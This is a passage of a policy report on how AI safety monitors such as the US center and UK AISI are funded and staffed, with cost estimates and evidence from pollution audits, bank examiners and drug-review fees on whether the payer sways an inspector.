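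Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody elects a foundation's trustees, who can change their priorities faster than voters can change a government. They also note that most donors interested in AI safety are in the United States, with a smaller group in Britain, and that these donors share assumptions about which risks matter. They would limit the share of the fund's money that any one donor or region could provide, and add money from several governments through an international body. They would treat developers' money as industry funding even if it arrived through a foundation.

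Limiting each donor's share protects a monitor from the loss of a donor more than from donors who all share the same assumptions. If the monitor needed $20 million a year and no donor could give more than 20%, it would need at least five donors, and losing one would cost it no more than $4 million. But all five could belong to the same intellectual movement. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charitable giving to where it does the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. An evaluator that takes no money from developers can therefore still struggle to persuade people that it is neutral.

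Donor money gives an evaluator firmer control over its resources than free computing does. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will, but counts a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. The paper also argues that independence requires access to models, the freedom to publish, and the means to keep testing as new models appear. A two-year grant doesn't secure any of these after it ends.

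### The atomic energy precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear facilities for decades with money from many governments, so its experience suggests how an international AI monitor might fare. Its members must pay assessed contributions, on a scale that their General Conference sets using the UN's principles, and can also make voluntary ones. VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a guide from a research center in Vienna, put the regular budget at 57% of the agency's expected resources for 2024 and 2025. Voluntary contributions made up most of the rest.

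Inspections depend mainly on the compulsory part. For 2026 the IAEA assessed its members about €172 million for nuclear verification, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It calculates these contributions separately from those for the rest of the regular budget, and some "shielded" members pay less than the base rate. A country cannot avoid its bill by declining an inspection, which makes the system stronger than an opt-in fee.

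Governments have still found ways to control the total. For years they let the IAEA's regular budget grow only with inflation, and later not even by that much, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, an analysis published by APLN, a network of former officials and experts in the Asia-Pacific. As the agency gained members and took on demanding inspections in Iraq and Iran, it turned to voluntary money, which let governments pay extra for the programs they considered vital while refusing a larger budget for everything else. The IAEA's 2025 budget listed €160.8 million of operating activities as "unfunded", meaning they would need voluntary money, next to a regular operating budget of €435.8 million.

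Members also pay late. According to APLN, the United States and China together owe 45% of the annual budget, roughly $250 million, and both have increasingly missed their deadlines. Delays in 2023 caused what the IAEA called "unprecedented liquidity challenges". In June 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations, which include inspections, unless it received significant payments soon. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reported American limits on funding for two nonproliferation agencies that the State Department itself had praised for advancing national security.

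The United States and China would probably also be the two largest payers to an international AI monitor, and they are home to most of the leading developers. The monitor could ask for payment a year in advance and keep a reserve, but it could not force either country to pay. If the two countries supplied 45% of a $20 million budget and both paid six months late, the monitor would have to cover a $4.5 million gap to keep its staff.

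Money would not guarantee access either. As of June 2026, the IAEA had been unable to inspect the Iranian nuclear sites affected by the previous year's war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). An AI monitor would also have to decide who runs its tests. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labeling data to designing tasks, but the reports do not show it running a model. If an international fund left all the computing to two or three members, those members would have much of the control over its findings.

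### What has to stay inside government

Some monitoring needs information that a government cannot share with an independent fund. A tester judging whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon may need to know which details are secret and which are already in textbooks. Comparing a foreign model with what intelligence agencies know about its developer raises the same problem. Staff who do this work need security clearances, and their findings may also be secret. The US center's evaluations are unclassified, so it has to work with other agencies on these questions.

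A fund that had to publish its evaluators' findings would also be a poor place to send early warnings. A developer that discovers its model can break into a common type of industrial control system needs to tell somebody who can alert the operators before criminals find out. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that Congress assign and fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls sensitive exports, to receive such reports.

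Bollinger and colleagues accept that their donor-funded monitor would have no power to collect classified information or compel companies to hand over data. They want government safety institutes, which already have relationships with developers, to act as intermediaries. For example, the monitor might notice suspicious activity in public records and ask an institute to examine the developer's private logs. The institute could confirm or dismiss the warning without revealing everything it had seen, so the monitor would have to decide how far to trust it.

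A federally funded research center could do some of the secret work without being an ordinary government office. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends one for the Commerce Department, arguing that it could compete with industry for staff while remaining independent of commercial interests. The nuclear weapons laboratories already work this way, with cleared employees who are not civil servants. But the government would still provide the money and set the tasks, so a minister could shrink the laboratory after an unwelcome finding. If a separate fund is denied access to secrets, it cannot protect the tests that use them.

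## How much adequate monitoring costs

Three research groups have published cost estimates for the US center, and one congressman has suggested a round number. The estimates range from $26 million a year for a basic center to $155 million a year for the most ambitious one, which would also need up to $275 million to set up. All three groups want a larger center.

### Rebuilding the $84 million estimate

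The Institute for Progress published its estimate in May 2026. The institute took the tasks that the Trump administration had given the center, mostly in the AI Action Plan, a national strategy released in July 2025, and worked out how many people each would need. It did this after talking to members of leading evaluation organizations and looking at staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. With $26 million, the center would run basic tests on new models and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. With $84 million, it would carry out every task.

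The larger version has four areas of work. Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, and running the evaluations and tracking AI progress at home and abroad would cost $13.7 million. Another $10.2 million would go to sharing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry. The last $3.5 million would pay to bring outside researchers into government through hiring, hackathons and joint projects with DARPA, the military's research agency.

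These add up to $52 million. The think tank's figure of about $350,000 per technical employee is the top ordinary federal salary multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other operating costs. If all $52 million went to staff, it would pay for about 149 people. The center would also need one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. The think tank then adds 10% for other overhead. Contracts and grants add 10% of the resulting total, and computing adds 8%. The table applies these rates and gives rounded figures in millions of dollars.

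| Item | One support employee per ten | One support employee per six |
|---|---|---|
| Four work areas | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Support staff | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Other overhead | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Contracts and grants | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Computing | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Total | 74.2 | 78.7 |

The published rates therefore give $74 million to $79 million, which is $5 million to $10 million short of the $84 million headline figure. One support employee for every four technical ones would close the gap, or the think tank's spreadsheet may include other costs. The think tank's summary also calls for "at least" $84 million, while its appendix calls for "up to" $84 million. The president's $27 million request is about a third of the total, whether that total comes from the published rates or the headline figure.

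Pay has the largest effect on the result because every other item is a percentage of staff costs. Each extra dollar spent on technical staff adds between $1.43 and $1.51 to the total. If the center had to spend $500,000 per employee to compete with AI companies, the same plan would cost $106 million to $112 million. The think tank uses a single rate for everyone and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. Those errors partly cancel out. The 10% for other overhead is harder to justify, since the 1.8 multiplier already reflects NIST's operating costs. Removing the 10% would lower the total by about $7 million.

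The think tank's most doubtful assumption is that tests will last for many years before they need major updates, so the engineers who build them could later move to running them. UK AISI had a different experience with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it uses to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network and expected it to last for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra then broke in on all 12 attempts. The test still separates that model from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, but it cannot show whether the next model is more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra. A center that has to keep replacing its tests could not move their builders to other work.

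### Estimates for a bigger job

The Center for a New American Security (2025), another think tank, estimated the cost at $59.2 million in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. Its plan has only 100 staff, including ten specialists each in cybersecurity, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence on models. Staff would cost $34.2 million, or $342,000 per employee, almost the same as in the Institute for Progress's estimate. The plan also allows $5 million for computing and $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, about three times what the Institute for Progress's rates give for contracts and grants. More of the expertise would therefore come from outside.

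The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, makes a much larger proposal. It estimates that the center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million for setup. The center would have 80 to 150 technical staff, no more than the Institute for Progress's equipped version, but it would also research how to keep AI systems under control. Its director would advise the president on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of national security officials.

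Most of the remaining gap probably comes from secure computing. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the center would have to run the model on its own machines. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The memo therefore proposes a facility cut off from outside networks and able to resist attacks by foreign governments. Existing data centers do not meet that standard, so part of the cost would be research into how to build one that does.

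The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour each, they would cost $2.8 million to $11.2 million to run all year. Security must therefore account for much of the setup cost. With that cost spread over five years, the full annual cost would be $98 million to $210 million. The center could start more cheaply by borrowing classified computers from the Department of Energy's laboratories, as the memo suggests, and decide later whether it needs its own.

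Representative Jay Obernolte's figure of about $100 million a year has no public breakdown. A broader bill that he drafted with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize the same amount, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That draft would also have the center license and oversee private auditors, work whose cost the Institute for Progress did not estimate. The $20 million in Obernolte's narrower bill is no better as an estimate of need. Transformer reports that the amount matches a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and that House rules prevented the bill from exceeding that ceiling. A June draft of the narrower bill, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would let the commerce secretary study how much funding the center should have.

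### What 8% buys in computing

At the Institute for Progress's rate, computing would cost $5.0 million to $5.3 million a year. Whether that is enough depends on which tests the center runs and how often it repeats them.

Many tests are cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the fastest Zero Energy run at $50. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests how well AI agents use websites, 300 tasks cost between $166 and about $800, excluding hosting, depending on the model and software. A $5 million budget would pay for more than 6,000 of these 300-task evaluations at the higher price.

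Other tests cost far more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one model once through a set of software problems that include images costs over $2,200. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts a full run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, at about $9,500. Falling prices may not solve this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the average cost of running one widely used coding test has stayed roughly constant, and that the cost for some models has risen to thousands of dollars.

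Repeating tests multiplies these costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, but ran each combination only once, and an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Running everything eight times would cost around $320,000. The center could afford that about 15 times a year, which seems ample for routine monitoring.

Harder tasks could still exhaust the budget. Companies charge for models by the token, a small piece of text, and evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* shows that low limits can make a model look less capable than it is. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, leading models could complete cyberattack tasks that would take a skilled person roughly two hours, with an 80% success rate. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that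 task length to about 14 hours at the same success rate. Tasks that take a person a week can require billions of tokens.

Suppose the center gave a model 100 such tasks, ran each task eight times and allowed a billion tokens per attempt. At $1 per million tokens, testing one model would cost $800,000, so a $5 million computing budget would cover six models a year. At $15 per million, the price Anthropic charged for text fed into its older Claude Opus 4.1, testing one model would cost $12 million. Investigating an incident can also be expensive. METR's $400,000 bill for its Hugging Face investigation would use up 8% of the same $5 million budget.

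The center could do more testing on the same budget by choosing its methods carefully. In one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 to run completed 40% of tasks, while another completed 42% for $171. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends a test once the result is precise enough. Its researchers are also trying to use cheaper runs to predict how a model would perform with a large token limit, but they have not yet solved that problem.

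An allowance of 8% therefore looks reasonable for the tests that most evaluators run now, but too low for a center that wants to measure week-long tasks across many models. The price of a run also leaves out the cost of building the test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The designers therefore had to make it realistic without knowing how a model would attack it. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, but if five people had worked full time on Zero Energy for its five months, their labor would have cost about $730,000 at the Institute for Progress's rate.

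### Three ways to decide what is enough

One way to judge a budget is by its share of government spending. The Center for a New American Security calculates that the US center received 0.00014% of the federal budget in fiscal 2025. The Institute for Progress estimates that the center would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its budget on AI testing as Britain does.

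The $850 million figure seems too high. It is 0.012% of the federal budget of about $7 trillion. UK AISI's £66 million is the same share of about £550 billion, but British public spending is around £1.3 trillion. The think tank may have counted only part of that spending, such as departmental budgets. Using the full amount gives a US equivalent of about $360 million. Even the corrected figure is a poor guide to the funding needed, because the cost of testing for bioweapons knowledge does not depend on how much a government spends on other things, such as pensions.

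Comparing the amounts directly avoids that problem. The Federation of American Scientists converted £100 million to about $125 million, and at that rate UK AISI receives around $82 million. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times the US center's $15 million, or just under $90 million. Both figures are close to the Institute for Progress's $84 million, but they only weakly confirm it because the think tank used UK AISI to check its staffing estimates. The comparison also depends on Britain having chosen the right amount, and the two budgets cover different things, since UK AISI's includes research grants but leaves out most of its supercomputing.

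The third method is to add up the cost of the center's assigned tasks, as the think tanks did. This gives $26 million if the center does only the minimum and $84 million if it does everything.

| Yardstick | Annual budget for the US center |
|---|---|
| Assigned tasks, minimum version | $26 million |
| Assigned tasks, Center for a New American Security | $59 million |
| Assigned tasks, full version | $84 million |
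| Same amount as UK AISI | $82 million to just under $90 million |
| Same share of all public spending as Britain | About $360 million |
| Same share, as the Institute for Progress calculates it | $850 million |

Costing the tasks is the most useful method for a legislator because it shows what work would be lost to a cut. Dropping the fourth work area would save about $15 million, including overheads, but the center would do little to shape international standards. The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the tasks. The AI Action Plan only recommends them, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that nearly two-fifths of the plan's recommendations involve the Commerce Department, so other offices there could take on some of the work.

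### The case against a larger budget

Critics of a larger budget can argue that the center would repeat others' work. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer paying for a set of tests, an academic group paying to reproduce part of it, and an auditor and a journalist each paying again. Few of them publish detailed results that the next group could reuse. The Institute for Progress partly agrees with the critics' argument. It thinks companies already test general capabilities well, so it assigns few staff to that work.

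But some repetition is necessary, since a monitor cannot check a developer's claim without running its own test. Avoiding duplicate runs would also save little, because computing is a small part of the budget. Sharing the work of building tests could save more. The British and American bodies already cooperate, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to the AI Security Institute.

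The United States could leave more of the testing to Britain. Transformer found that developers' safety reports on three recent models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by the US center. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI argues that the United States should be able to do such work itself because the developers are American. Relying on Britain would also leave the US center without its own evidence if UK AISI changed its priorities or lost access to a model.

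Difficulty hiring is a stronger objection. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) attributes the government's trouble recruiting AI specialists to slow hiring, uncompetitive pay and jobs with little prestige. Obernolte's bill would exempt up to 15 experts from the normal pay rules, about a tenth of the staff that the $84 million plan implies for its four work areas. According to Roll Call, Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove that limit but withdrew it, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear. Kratsios told Congress that the center should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Short stays might attract people who do not want a government career, but the center would have to replace them more often.

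UK AISI's growth gives a rough idea of how quickly a monitor can hire. It had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, an increase of roughly 30 a year. At that pace, the US center would need more than three years to add 100 people. If its budget rose to $84 million immediately, the center would probably leave much of the money unspent, or spend it on contractors before it had enough experts to supervise them. Congress could instead raise the budget in stages as the center fills its posts.

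## Whether monitors paid by companies go easier on them

A well-funded monitor could still go easy on the companies that fund it. There is little direct evidence on whether government AI monitors do this, because taxpayers pay for almost all of them. The best evidence comes from older kinds of inspection. Economists have run an experiment on pollution auditors in India, and have compared American bank examiners who rate the same banks but work for agencies that are funded differently.

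### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories in the experiment choose and pay a private firm to do the audit. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send their report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. The regulator trusted the audit reports so little that its reviews of them were mostly a formality. The rules nevertheless look strict on paper. Each audit team needs four members with technical degrees, and the regulator recertifies the team every two years. A firm cannot audit the same factory for more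 than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

Prices supported that view. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but visiting a typical textile plant and analyzing all the required samples cost around 40,000 rupees ($800). At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking every measurement they reported.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

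In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew their readings might be checked, but not at which plants. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

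Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution from pipes and chimneys in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that let a plant pass without making it look suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit.

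The new system cut false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But its auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants in the new system than in the old one, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones cannot explain the result. The firms behaved differently depending on who had chosen them, how they were paid and whether anyone might check their work.

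Factories in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary, which lets researchers combine pollutants measured in different units.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

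The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were real, because the plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

### What the experiment can say about payment

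The new system changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and whether anyone checked, all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending direct payment by the factory. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If factories had kept choosing their auditors, a central pool could have paid the most lenient ones. Assigned auditors who earned too little to take samples would still have had to invent some numbers. Auditors who earned more but were not checked could still have taken bribes.

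There are some clues about the effects of separate parts of the new system. When accuracy began to affect pay at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else could have contributed, but the jump is hard to explain without the change in pay. Checks may also have improved accuracy by themselves. Late in the experiment, audit firms became more accurate at plants in the old system after the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients there.

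Even if each reading had only a 20% chance of being measured again, independent of the others, an auditor who invented one reading at each of ten plants would face an 89% chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them.

Supporters of pooled funds for AI audits often cite this experiment, but it supports their plan for assigning evaluators more strongly than their plan for raising the money. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat pool themselves, so factories in the new system were not paying for their audits even indirectly. A compulsory charge on factories might have worked just as well, since no factory could have used it to reward a particular auditor, but nobody tested that.

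Credit ratings provide some evidence that the amount of business at stake matters. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business to lose. An AI evaluator that gets half its income from one developer is in a similar position, but a government monitor that bills every large developer under a law has less to fear from displeasing any one of them.

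### Bank examiners who take turns

Banks have some choice of supervisor, and a risky bank may seek out a lenient one. This usually makes it hard to tell whether a lenient supervisor allowed the risk or attracted a bank that was already risky. Under a 1994 American law, state and federal examiners take turns at state-chartered banks, usually switching every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so a consistent difference between their ratings probably comes from the examiners.

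*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare the ratings each bank received from federal and state examiners. Examiners score a bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements, then give an overall rating. Federal examiners lowered the overall rating almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners raised ratings more often, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for management, the score that depends most on an examiner's judgment.

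When federal examiners were in charge, banks responded by reporting more bad loans and holding more capital, and they made lower profits. Their new lending did not grow more slowly, at least in the short run, so there was no sign that the stricter supervision was restricting credit.

The lenient ratings may have delayed needed fixes at banks. A bank whose federal ratings had been much harsher than its state ratings was more likely to end up on the list of problem banks. A gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of cause, since they could not randomly assign lenient supervisors to states.

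Payment may not explain the pattern, because the state and federal agencies differ in much more than their funding. State banking departments charge the banks they examine, while the two federal agencies in the study, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, charge nothing for these examinations. But state officials also answer to a state government, work closer to the banks and often have fewer resources.

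Agarwal and colleagues did not have the exact fees, so they used bank size as a substitute, because state fees rise with a bank's assets. State examiners were more lenient toward larger banks. But larger banks also employ more local people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to switch supervisors, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of fees.

The table shows how much wider the gap between state and federal ratings became when each factor changed by one standard deviation.

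| Factor | Approximate increase in state leniency relative to federal examiners |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | 50% |
| Larger bank | 30% |
| Fewer examiners moving on to jobs in finance | 25% |
| Weaker growth in local house prices | 20% |
| Less of the department's budget spent on training | 10% |

Concern for the local economy had the largest effect on how lenient state officials were. When a state official downgrades a struggling bank during a recession, the state may lose jobs and loans, and federal officials have less reason to worry about one state's economy. State officials were lenient when strict supervision was probably most useful.

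States where many examiners later took jobs in finance were stricter, although they should have been the most lenient if examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that banks and other financial companies hire the more capable examiners. States that spent more on training and had more experienced staff were also stricter, but the number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to the assets supervised made no clear difference. An AI monitor might therefore gain very little from doubling its staff if the new people did not know how to test a model.

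In *Inconsistent Regulators*, an earlier draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) said that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states. A year later, they tested several measures of corruption and found no support for that explanation. Their research is good evidence that two agencies applying the same rules can reach different results. It is only weak evidence about the effect of fees, and does not prove that fees corrupt supervisors.

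Comparing countries does not help much either. *Who Pays for Banking Supervision?* (Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast, 2007) found that supervision is more often publicly funded where the central bank does it, whereas a separate financial authority is more likely to charge the banks. If banks failed more often in countries that charge them, the cause might be the charge or the kind of agency that collects it.

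### Drug reviews and the pressure of a deadline

A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies that apply to sell new prescription drugs, and fees now cover well over half of what it spends on reviewing human drugs. A company can't take its application to a different American regulator, and the FDA doesn't refund the fee if it rejects the drug, so a single rejection costs the agency little or nothing in fees.

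The pressure comes through the terms of the law, which Congress renews every five years after the FDA negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will work. The current goals are to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six. Companies want speed because each month of delay costs them sales, and patients waiting for a useful drug want it too. But a reviewer who still has doubts in the ninth month of a standard review has to approve the drug, reject it or miss the target, and if the FDA often misses its targets, its next negotiation will be harder.

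Reviews became faster after 1992. The fees also paid for more reviewers, which should have made reviews both faster and better. Researchers have disagreed about whether drugs approved shortly before a deadline have more safety problems later, and part of the argument has been over errors in the data. Even a firm answer would be better evidence about the effect of deadlines than about the effect of who pays, because Congress could set the same deadlines for an agency funded entirely by taxes.

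An AI levy could create similar pressure. Suppose developers agreed to support one if the monitor promised to finish each test within two weeks. The monitor could meet that deadline by giving the model less computing power or fewer attempts at each task. UK AISI's cyberattack tests showed that tight limits can hide what a model is able to do, so a rushed test could produce a reassuring report even if nobody had asked the monitor to be lenient.

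### A levy removes one kind of pressure

Gujarat's auditors competed for customers, and a reputation for leniency helped them win business. A government monitor funded by a compulsory levy does not compete for customers. Developers pay the same amount whether its report is harsh or mild, and they cannot switch to a more lenient monitor unless they leave the jurisdiction or change the law. The strongest evidence against payment by companies therefore concerns one form of it, in which each company hires its own examiner.

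Where testing is voluntary, a developer can respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. A tax-funded monitor that needs the developer's permission to test can therefore lose work by displeasing it, even though the developer doesn't pay the monitor. In this respect, such a monitor may be closer to Gujarat's old system than a levy-funded monitor with a legal right to test is.

Private evaluators are in a similar position even when they work for free. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer invites them or commissions and pays for them. The developer sets the terms in both cases. An unpaid evaluator that wants to be invited back has some of the same reasons to go easy on the developer as a paid one seeking another contract.

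The monitor's powers also affect what companies will want from it. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, so a company has much to gain from a faster or more favorable decision. UK AISI and the US center cannot block a release, so a developer has less reason to press them for approval and more reason to argue about which results they publish, when, and in what words. Bias in these choices is harder to spot than bias in an approval, because others can later investigate a decision to approve a dangerous product, while leaving out an awkward test may leave no public trace.

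Publishing accurate results might also do less good than it did in Gujarat, where the regulator punished serious violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once. The most polluting plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cleaned up the most once their emissions became harder to hide. An AI developer might respond to an accurate report because customers or politicians read it, but a monitor without enforcement powers cannot count on that.

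### Who chooses the evaluator

Limiting how long an evaluator can serve the same company protects the evaluator's independence only if someone other than the company picks the replacement. Such limits are a popular safeguard, and three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission once recommended compulsory rotation for the auditors of American companies. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were routinely inventing results. Factories had to change auditors occasionally but could choose the next one, so auditors still benefited from being lenient.

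Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping around for a favorable auditor. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and people to wait before moving from auditing to the industry or back. The bank study is a reason for caution about the waiting period, because states whose examiners often found jobs in finance had stricter supervision. A long ban could therefore drive away the people a monitor most needs. A short ban on working for a company the person has just examined would be less likely to do that.

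Working closely with a company can make monitors less impartial even when an outsider assigns them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Those evaluators should learn things that a visitor would miss. But they will also spend their days with the people they are evaluating, and psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. The Gujarat results are mildly encouraging, since better incentives made the same auditors more honest. However, those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the results may not apply to evaluators who work inside a company.

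A company that sets the terms of a government monitor's tests has influence similar to that of a company that chooses its own evaluator. Fixing those terms in advance in a written access agreement would probably do more for the monitor's independence than replacing a modest levy with tax money.

### Who controls the total

The OECD surveys economic regulators separately about where their money comes from and how governments decide how much they need. The distinction is useful because two monitors funded entirely by developers could still have very different incentives. A monitor that has to negotiate its budget with the industry every year has much more reason to worry about how developers will react to its next report than one whose budget is set by law for five years.

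A monitor's pay should not depend on its findings. Gujarat's new system set the auditor's basic fee before the first visit. Pay later varied with the auditor's accuracy, but not with whether the factory passed. In 2008 the attorney general of New York reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required clients to pay up front. A client could no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the rating, but it still chose the agency, so it could take its next security to a different one.

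Monitors must also be paid enough to do the work. The old price of an audit in Gujarat was about 60% of what proper measurements cost at a typical textile plant, so even an auditor who didn't want to please its client had to lose money, skip samples or find a client willing to pay more. A tax-funded monitor can also be underfunded. If Congress gave the US center enough money for a quick test of each model but expected a thorough one, the center would have to test fewer models or test them badly. Outsiders would have more trouble noticing bad tests than missing ones.

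### Who checks the work

Research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which Duflo and colleagues cite, found that higher wages reduced corruption only when there was a reasonable chance of an audit. Raising an AI monitor's pay may help it recruit, but higher pay alone is a poor defense against bias. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, donors, investors and insurers fund independent analysis of the quality of audits and auditors, and that the results be made public.

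AI tests are easier to check than factory pollution readings in one way. A developer can preserve the exact version of a model that the monitor tested, and a second team can run the same tasks on it. Pollution changes from day to day, so an auditor and a college can get different readings even if both are honest. If the US center had a computing budget of $5 million and a second team repeated a fifth of its tests, the extra computing would cost about $1 million. Staff would add to that, though repeating tests would take far fewer people than designing them.

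Repeating a test catches only some kinds of error. The colleges in Gujarat measured known pollutants in a standard way, but no such method exists for measuring the most dangerous thing a model can do. If the first team used weak instructions or allowed too few attempts, a second team that copied its method would get the same reassuring result. The second team should therefore repeat some tests exactly and also try to beat the first team's result with its own methods.

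Any reward for evaluators should depend on the accuracy of their findings, whether those are good or bad for the company. Paying them for each failure they find would encourage exaggeration. Gujarat's auditors instead earned their bonus when their readings matched repeat measurements, whatever the results.

The British and American monitors could each retest a random sample of the models the other had examined, since they already work together and are funded by different governments. A similar comparison arose by accident in bank supervision when state and federal examiners started taking turns. Banks were more likely to run into serious trouble if their state examiners had rated them much more leniently than the federal examiners had. A large gap between two monitors' findings on the same model would be a good reason to test it again before relying on the milder report.

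## Whether governments interfere with the monitors they pay for

Tax funding makes a monitor independent of the companies it tests but leaves it dependent on ministers, who have policies to defend. A minister may not want a government laboratory to announce that a favored company's model is dangerous, or that a rival country's model is nearly as good. The most extensive example so far is the American center in 2026. Between April and November, it lost two directors and changed its name. Officials reportedly halted some of its public reports, and the White House reportedly took over part of its supervision. Its annual appropriation did not change during this period.

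### The US center from April to November

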